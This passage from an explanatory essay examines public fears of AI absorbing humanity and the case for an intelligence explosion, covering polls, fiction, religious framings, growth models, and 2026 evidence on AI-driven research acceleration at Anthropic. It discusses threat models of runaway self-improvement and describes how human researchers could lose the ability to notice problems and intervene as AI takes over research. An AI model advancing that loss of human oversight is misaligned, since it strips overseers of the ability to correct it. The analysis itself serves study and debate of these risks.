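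Older polls do not show a clear trend. A British Science Association survey covered in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) found that 36% of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Fear may well have grown in between, but the two polls covered different countries and asked different questions.

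### Attitudes to brain implants

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about something closer to the merger that Kurzweil hopes for: a brain chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately (*Computer chips in human brains*). Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. For themselves, 20% wanted a chip and 78% did not.

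Several follow-up questions concern what absorption would take away. Seventy percent said widespread use of brain chips would probably go too far in eliminating natural differences between people. About half expected unwanted changes to the brain to happen often. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip, which would make joining less of a free choice. More respondents expected chips to worsen people's judgement and decisions (31%) than to improve them (24%). Pew did not ask about linking one brain to another.

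Few respondents objected to the hardware as such. Pew Research Center found that 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people to move, whereas only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought. Being able to turn a chip's effects on and off would make widespread use more acceptable to 59%, which suggests that many people would mind a merger less if they could leave it. But a person can find something more acceptable and still not want it, so Vanian (2022) misread the result in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* by concluding that six in ten would consider having a chip if they could switch it off.

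There are few more recent figures. After the company Neuralink announced its first human implant in January 2024, YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider a brain chip, and 20% said they would, including 25% of men and 15% of women.

### Did fiction put the fear there?

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the Associated Press-NORC poll, told a reporter that people relate to *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern about AI was jobs, including his own, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. That worry doesn't seem to have come from the film, though the film gave him a way to talk about AI.

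Other evidence about where the fear comes from is just as indirect. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 answered and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, while *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* got two mentions each. The researchers considered these numbers too small to support a conclusion. People can also pick up an idea from a film without remembering the film. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, which screenwriters have used to depict AI for decades.

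Two figures from the same survey are evidence that fiction is not the only cause of the fear. Only 13% of respondents had heard the idea that people might become more machine than human, but 38% were concerned about it. So at least a quarter of respondents were worried by an idea they did not remember hearing before. A single sentence describing the idea was enough to worry them, unless they had forgotten encountering it in fiction, for example through the Cybermen in Doctor Who.

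Similar fears are also older than the films that people now blame. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspaper predictions from the 1940s that thinking machines would turn people into "degenerate serfs" or "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". *The Terminator* cannot have caused those fears, but Forster's and Čapek's stories could have, since both were already in print.

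People have become more pessimistic about AI as they have used it more. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* describes growing pessimism alongside growing understanding. Experience or news may be causing the pessimism that people attribute to films. But these are national totals, so the people who started using AI may not be the ones who became pessimistic.

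Comparing viewers of frightening films with everyone else would not show whether the films cause fear either, because anxious people might seek such films out or avoid them. Not all such comparisons find more fear among viewers. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults for *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016) and found that those who could recall more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots.

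To test whether a story causes fear, researchers have to decide at random who reads it. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did this in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Before 75 people met a humanlike robot, some read a short story about it, some read an information leaflet and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reminded some Americans of armed AIs from popular culture. The reminder had no direct effect on attitudes overall, but it increased opposition to the weapons among people who followed popular culture closely.

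These experiments suggest that fiction can increase or reduce unease, depending on the story and the audience. Neither used a story about absorption. To test that directly, researchers could show some people an episode about the Borg, others an equally grim story in which machines kill people but don't absorb them, and others something harmless. They would then measure fear of being absorbed separately from fear of AI in general, and ideally measure both again some weeks later.

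Fiction may also have an effect by influencing the people who build AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI narratives are by and for young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". Dihal adds that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which she calls a storytelling device. Singler's claim is an opinion rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible, since Vinge himself wrote novels.

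### Are stories evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that no film is a good guide to the future, which would mean that a film alone cannot justify a fear. He complained that discussions of AI kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were past cases to learn from. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one that will entertain and fill in its details. Even people who reject the story may still start their own forecast from it and adjust too little.

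The argument becomes more exact with a rule from probability theory. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if the claim is false)

The Borg in *Star Trek* are almost no evidence about whether AI will one day absorb people. They have machinery because of a television budget, which would have been the same whatever AI does in the future. The show was therefore about as likely to have the Borg whether or not AI will absorb people, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. A well-informed novelist might put real research into a story, but then the research is the evidence, and readers can assess it without the story.

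Even if all of this is true, fiction can still help people think about absorption. People can't estimate the probability of an outcome they have never thought of, and stories can introduce them to new ones. Forster imagined absorption through dependence decades before anyone built a system that could cause it. Readers can learn of the possibility from him, but they need other sources to judge how likely it is. Stories can also help with questions of value. In *The End of Evangelion*, Shinji leaves the joined world because nobody separate would be left there to love him, and that reason is worth considering even though he is fictional.

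A vivid possibility tends to feel probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and gave higher figures. This cannot be right, because two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. But the invasion gave the forecasters a plausible reason for the suspension. Likewise, absorption by cyborgs who travel in cubes and serve a queen is less probable than absorption of some kind, even though it is easier to picture.

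Dismissing absorption because it appears in science fiction is also a mistake. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), and the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. But the example is chosen with hindsight, since Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which has not happened.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist, raises a different objection in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2023). She argues that AI in science fiction is mostly a dramatic device and a metaphor for human problems, and that reading it literally distracts from what governments and companies already do with AI, such as surveilling and scoring people. On this view, the Borg are more useful for thinking about conformity than for forecasting. But conformity is part of what people fear about absorption through dependence,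 so the metaphor may be more useful here than the literal reading.

### A religious hope, or a religious dread

Some critics trace the idea of the singularity to religion rather than fiction. The science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in 2008, and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's description of it as "the rapture for nerds". The rapture is the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil answers that his predictions rest on data about the exponential growth of computing.

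In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found a shared pattern. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated from the present world, and expect a new one that will end the division and give its inhabitants purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the bad side is the slow and mortal body, and the new world is one of machine intelligence.

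*Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) describes Singler's fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in the singularity, where she found both hope and dread. A 2026 opinion column in Fair Observer expresses only dread. It predicts that people will become to AI what chickens are to people, and places humanity in a "countdown towards henhouse grounds". Even this column does not predict absorption, because people would remain separate beings.

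Geraci's pattern fits merger better than absorption. In an apocalypse the saved usually enter the new world as themselves, as Kurzweil expects to. Losing oneself in something greater is closer to mysticism. Some mystical traditions treat union with God, or the end of the separate self, as the highest goal. A mystic might not find the ending of Asimov's "The Last Question" frightening.

Religious Americans are not drawn to brain chips, however. Pew Research Center found that 81% of the highly religious thought widespread use of the chips would meddle with nature and cross a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. Among atheists, 61% saw it as another way people try to better themselves. This could mean that the hope has little to do with religion, or that it appeals most to people who have no other religion to meet the need.

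Neither reading would show whether the singularity will happen, because people's motives for believing something don't determine whether it is true. Predictions of nuclear war also describe fire from the sky and the end of the world, yet nuclear missiles exist. A religious motive matters when someone offers their own confidence as evidence, because a person who longs to live forever would probably be confident anyway. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on anyone's confidence, and engineers can test its steps.

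## Could AI improve itself explosively?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a couple of sentences, but it depends on four premises:

1. People can build AI that matches them at AI research.
2. AI of that kind can build better AI.
3. The gains continue from one generation to the next.
4. Nothing stops the process first.

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Chalmers argues more cautiously that people will build human-level AI, followed by "AI+" and then "AI++", unless a "defeater" intervenes. AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. In a commentary, Prinz (2013) notes that defeaters include natural disasters and a lack of motivation.

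The argument for explosive self-improvement depends mostly on the premise that the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose an AI designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor designs one that is 5% more capable than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better machine, as Good imagined, but none is ever 22% better than the first.

Chalmers saw that his argument had to rule this out, so he assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He said that denying this assumption was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he was later mildly disappointed that none of the 27 people who commented on his paper for a journal had focused on it.

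The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. The two do differ, since a stronger chess player is not necessarily better at writing chess programs. Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a great deal of skilled design effort would go into improving AI and would produce large gains. In Thorstad's view, many of Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like without giving evidence that it will happen.

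He is right that a plausible description is not evidence. But the disputed premise can be expressed as a number, which economists have tried to estimate.

### A model of the feedback

The simplest model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Let A be software ability, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed amount of hardware. Let R be all the research on AI software done so far. The model links them like this:

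A = R^r

The exponent r is the return to research, the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. If AI does all the research, then the pace of research depends on how able the AI is:

dR/dt = A

R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for A to double. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the AI does that research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

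| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 12, 13.8, 15.9 | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Above r = 1 progress speeds up, and below it progress slows down, even though AI does all the research in every row.

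The twelve months used in the table is only a round number. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months. Using that figure would halve every time in the table. They also expect that AI companies could run far more automated researchers than they have human ones, so the first doubling after full automation might be even faster.

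At r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months, when A becomes infinite in the model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this would really happen. The infinity comes from applying the equation at every scale, including scales where other factors would determine growth.

Whether growth has a mathematical singularity would also matter little to people living through it. Ord points out that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. If the doublings took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), each would be shorter than the last, but their total would grow without limit. The first ten would take 35 months, which is less than the 40 months they take at r = 2.

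The growth that would replace the infinity depends on how long one round of the feedback takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This requires infinitely many rounds, so their length has to shrink towards zero. Real rounds include building factories or training models, and it's hard to see how anyone could do either instantly. If a round never took less than three months and each one doubled the AI's ability, ability would grow at most sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a fast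 exponential when they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues that r is 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15. That corresponds to a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so chess software could be on either side of the threshold of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large and their range includes values below 1. They warn that the available measures of research effort and output are very imperfect.

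Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that r is about 1 for language models. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, assuming that both have been tripling every year. But the published estimates of software progress that they collect vary widely. If efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and effort still tripled, r would be 0.83. Another estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r 2.1. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes two decades at the lower value and about three years at the higher one.

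In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed at the higher figures, between 1.2 and 1.9, after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

So the assumption Thorstad attacked now has some evidence behind it, but not enough to settle the matter. All the estimates also come from years when people did most of the research and their computing power was growing fast, while the model assumes that AI does most of the research without fast growth in computing power.

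### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found declining research productivity in farming and medicine. Adding researchers also wastes some effort because some of them duplicate each other's work.

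The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, but an explosion is possible because the AI's speed rises by 100% in the meantime. Over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Ideas about chips got much harder to find, but chip technology would still have exploded if better chips could have done all the work of designing and making their successors.

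The objection would succeed if AI research yielded smaller returns to effort than chip research, now or in the future. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms of all kinds over several decades, in which close to half the families of algorithms hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. AI software has so far been closer to the faster-improving group. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some of the best evidence against an explosion is that AI working alone on algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. A high r estimated from past data would not rule that out.

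### Experiments need computing power and time

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a million automated researchers shared the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest models. It still could if small experiments predict what will work at full size. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers might discover better ways to do so. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient software reduces the computing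 power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

Better algorithms might also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic advances have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, once algorithms make full use of the computing power available for training, better ones add nothing until someone builds more data centres. But the pattern may exist because companies expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for methods that would suit large models. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

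Training time is harder to reduce. A leading training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or shorten runs by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. This seems to be the strongest objection to the model's prediction of infinite growth, though it is a much weaker objection to very fast growth.

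### Some tasks resist automation

If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, even if AI finished everything else instantly. People might still be needed, for example, to decide which problems are worth working on or to judge results that no automatic test can score.

The same limit applies to the software that AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even eliminating that process's computation would only double overall efficiency. Some components are also already close to their limits, since code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at and stalls when the other parts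 limit further gains.

One reply is that the first premise already excludes this, because AI that matches people at all AI research leaves no tasks that only people can do. The objection is then a reason to expect such AI to take longer to build, rather than to expect that it would fail to explode. Another reply comes from a model of software and hardware by the researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation can produce an explosion even though some tasks lag behind. Nobody has good data on which tasks will lag or for how long.

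While people still do part of the work, the feedback is weaker than in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for recent models is 9%, with signs that it is rising.

### Intelligence is not a single quantity

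François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, wrote a well-known essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his own summary of it, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He also says that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in people's heads, and that people's environment, not their brains, currently holds them back.

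Chollet also argues from experience that, of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). That is true of brains working alone, but people build AI together. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These AIs would also have access to everything that civilisation has written down. If Chollet is right that intelligence resides mostly in the wider system, a million AIs with that access are a much better candidate for an intelligence explosion than one brain. His point about the environment is stronger, because it is a more general form of the objection about experiments.

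Some critics argue that no mind can be intelligent in every possible world, because a strategy that works in one must fail in another. A participant in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* answers that a superintelligent machine would only need to outperform people in this universe. That seems right, since a machine can be better than people at everything they do without being good at every possible task.

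Measurement is a more serious problem. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo rating scale. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so those odds have improved exponentially. It is not obvious which scale measures intelligence, and a claim that intelligence will explode may be true on one scale and false on another.

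The simple model avoids this difficulty by letting A stand for efficiency. But, as Ord says of similar models, it then describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Even unlimited copies of a system can't do a task that the system itself is unable to do. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, and broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though narrow progress could spill over into broad abilities. For example, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

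A narrow explosion might therefore not produce a superintelligence. An AI that was very good at speeding up code might be no better than its predecessors at understanding what someone wants or running their life.

### Exponential trends flatten

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of human population figures. More people had meant faster growth, as in a model with r above 1, and their curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade as people started having smaller families, a change the equation could not have shown.

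An intelligence explosion will also level off at some point. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, and of what an AI can learn from the available data. An explosion can also stall soon after it starts because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

The reply is that a ceiling matters only if it is low. Von Foerster's curve closely fit many centuries of population growth before it failed. No one has shown that the ceiling for AI is near human ability, and there are reasons to doubt it. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, but data centres face neither limit. Chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997 and have kept improving, so in at least this one game, human ability was not a natural stopping point.

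The objection does rule out one common idea of how an explosion would end, with an AI that knows everything and reasons perfectly. An AI that levelled off at ten times human ability would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could fail to predict the weather a month ahead.

### Why the speed matters

A fast explosion would compress years of progress into months. A slow one could have the same result over decades, which is compatible with Chalmers's argument. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for the step beyond it. Prinz concluded in 2013 that nobody then alive would live to see AI++. Few researchers would say that so confidently now, but most AI researchers have not expected a sudden leap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites surveys in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI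 that matches people in all areas.

The speed of progress matters more here than the shape of the growth curve. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but each year would still bring a decade of progress.

The speed of improvement matters to the fear of absorption because it affects whether people would have time to choose. At r = 1, the thousandfold improvement in the table takes a decade. People could watch what happened to the first users who handed over their decisions or accepted implants, and change their minds about doing the same. Parliaments could pass laws and amend them. At r = 2, the same improvement takes less than four years. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion would leave less time to avoid dangers, including by agreeing not to develop certain abilities.

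They also describe how human researchers could lose the ability to intervene. As AI takes over the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice what has gone wrong. This would be a small case of absorption through dependence, and it would affect the people best placed to slow the research down. As the research sped up, they could check less of it without asking another AI.

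The speed of self-improvement would also affect which kind of absorption was more likely. Merging through brain implants requires surgery and clinical trials, which take years however clever the designer is, and each patient must agree to the operation. Software can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight through devices they already own. In a fast explosion, people could come to rely on a system far beyond their understanding long before anyone could offer them a way to merge with it.

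## Has an intelligence explosion begun?

An intelligence explosion is under way if AI is improving faster than it used to, if AI's own work on AI research is causing the increase, and if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Impressive abilities are not enough, because abilities can grow enormously at a steady pace. AI writing most of a company's code is not enough either, since writing code may not have been what limited the pace of research.

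By the end of November 2026, there was fairly good evidence that one company, Anthropic, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and weaker evidence that AI was the main cause. Nobody had shown that the acceleration was causing further acceleration.

A technology can help make its own successor without causing runaway progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, calls this "weak recursion" in *Iron Makes Iron*. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades, but chips have not improved at a runaway pace.

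### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve, is always much shorter and better indicates how much work someone can hand over without checking it.

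GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute for the 80% horizon, are closer to four months. A horizon grows about seventeenfold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, but eightfold if it doubles every four months.

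Time horizons can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. The test has only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more. Once a model succeeds at most of them, it fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its chance of success drops to 50%.

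The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, shows an earlier acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. But in its data up to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year, so the pace has hardly changed since the acceleration. The acceleration also began when AI was doing very little AI research, so a more likely cause than an intelligence explosion is that companies had started training models to reason at length before answering.

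### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a large change in how its staff work, but the figure doesn't measure how fast research progresses, because tasks AI can't do still limit the pace.

A better measure is how much of the research AI can do without close supervision. In an index Anthropic published in September, Chan and colleagues reported that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It called this an automated research intern and aims to have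 an automated researcher by March 2028. However, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Both companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work its models were leading. METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic used its earlier staff survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey showed little. It noted that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

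A company might have reason to overstate or understate such figures. Rapid progress impresses investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But rapid progress also brings the company closer to the point where its safety policy calls for stronger precautions.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from outsiders whom Anthropic allowed to look at its internal data. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

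In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

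Later estimates came from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it with METR's figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The table lists the estimates.

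| Estimate | How much faster than before | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August, public version | Less than 2 times | Brinsa |
| The same report, private version | Just under 2 times | Brinsa |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* |
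| METR's analysis of Anthropic's own capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| METR's range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| METR's analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |

All of these estimates show some acceleration, but a speed-up of 1.1 would be hard to tell from noise. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models matters because a company's own progress can speed up as it catches up with its rivals, without the best AI in the world improving any faster. This may partly explain why Anthropic's index shows a doubling while Epoch's public index stayed roughly steady. Another reason is that METR could include three unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise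 no change of pace.

A one-time jump in ability might come from a lucky discovery, whereas a self-improving process should keep producing faster gains. An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*). Too few models have come out since the change to tell from the graph alone how much of the gain was a jump.

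The index also covers tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI to practise on than messy ones. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look faster than it is. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

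Anthropic went further than it had before in a filing on 10 November, five days after METR published. It said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Anthropic based its claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, though the people who made it can see the unreleased models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, Anthropic said that this particular model had not met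 the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI the company would be making 1.2 units a year.

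Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, points out that doubling progress requires far more than doubling what researchers get done. Suppose that better software and growing computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while computing power grows no faster, software has to contribute three. If software used to contribute two units and computing power one, software has to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before.

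Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of the work. Doubling progress then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher speed.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is close to Cotra's estimate that tripling software progress would take about ten times as much work, but the agreement may be a coincidence. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If work mattered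 twice as much as computing power for experiments, tripling software progress would take only about five times as much work.

### The case against an explosion

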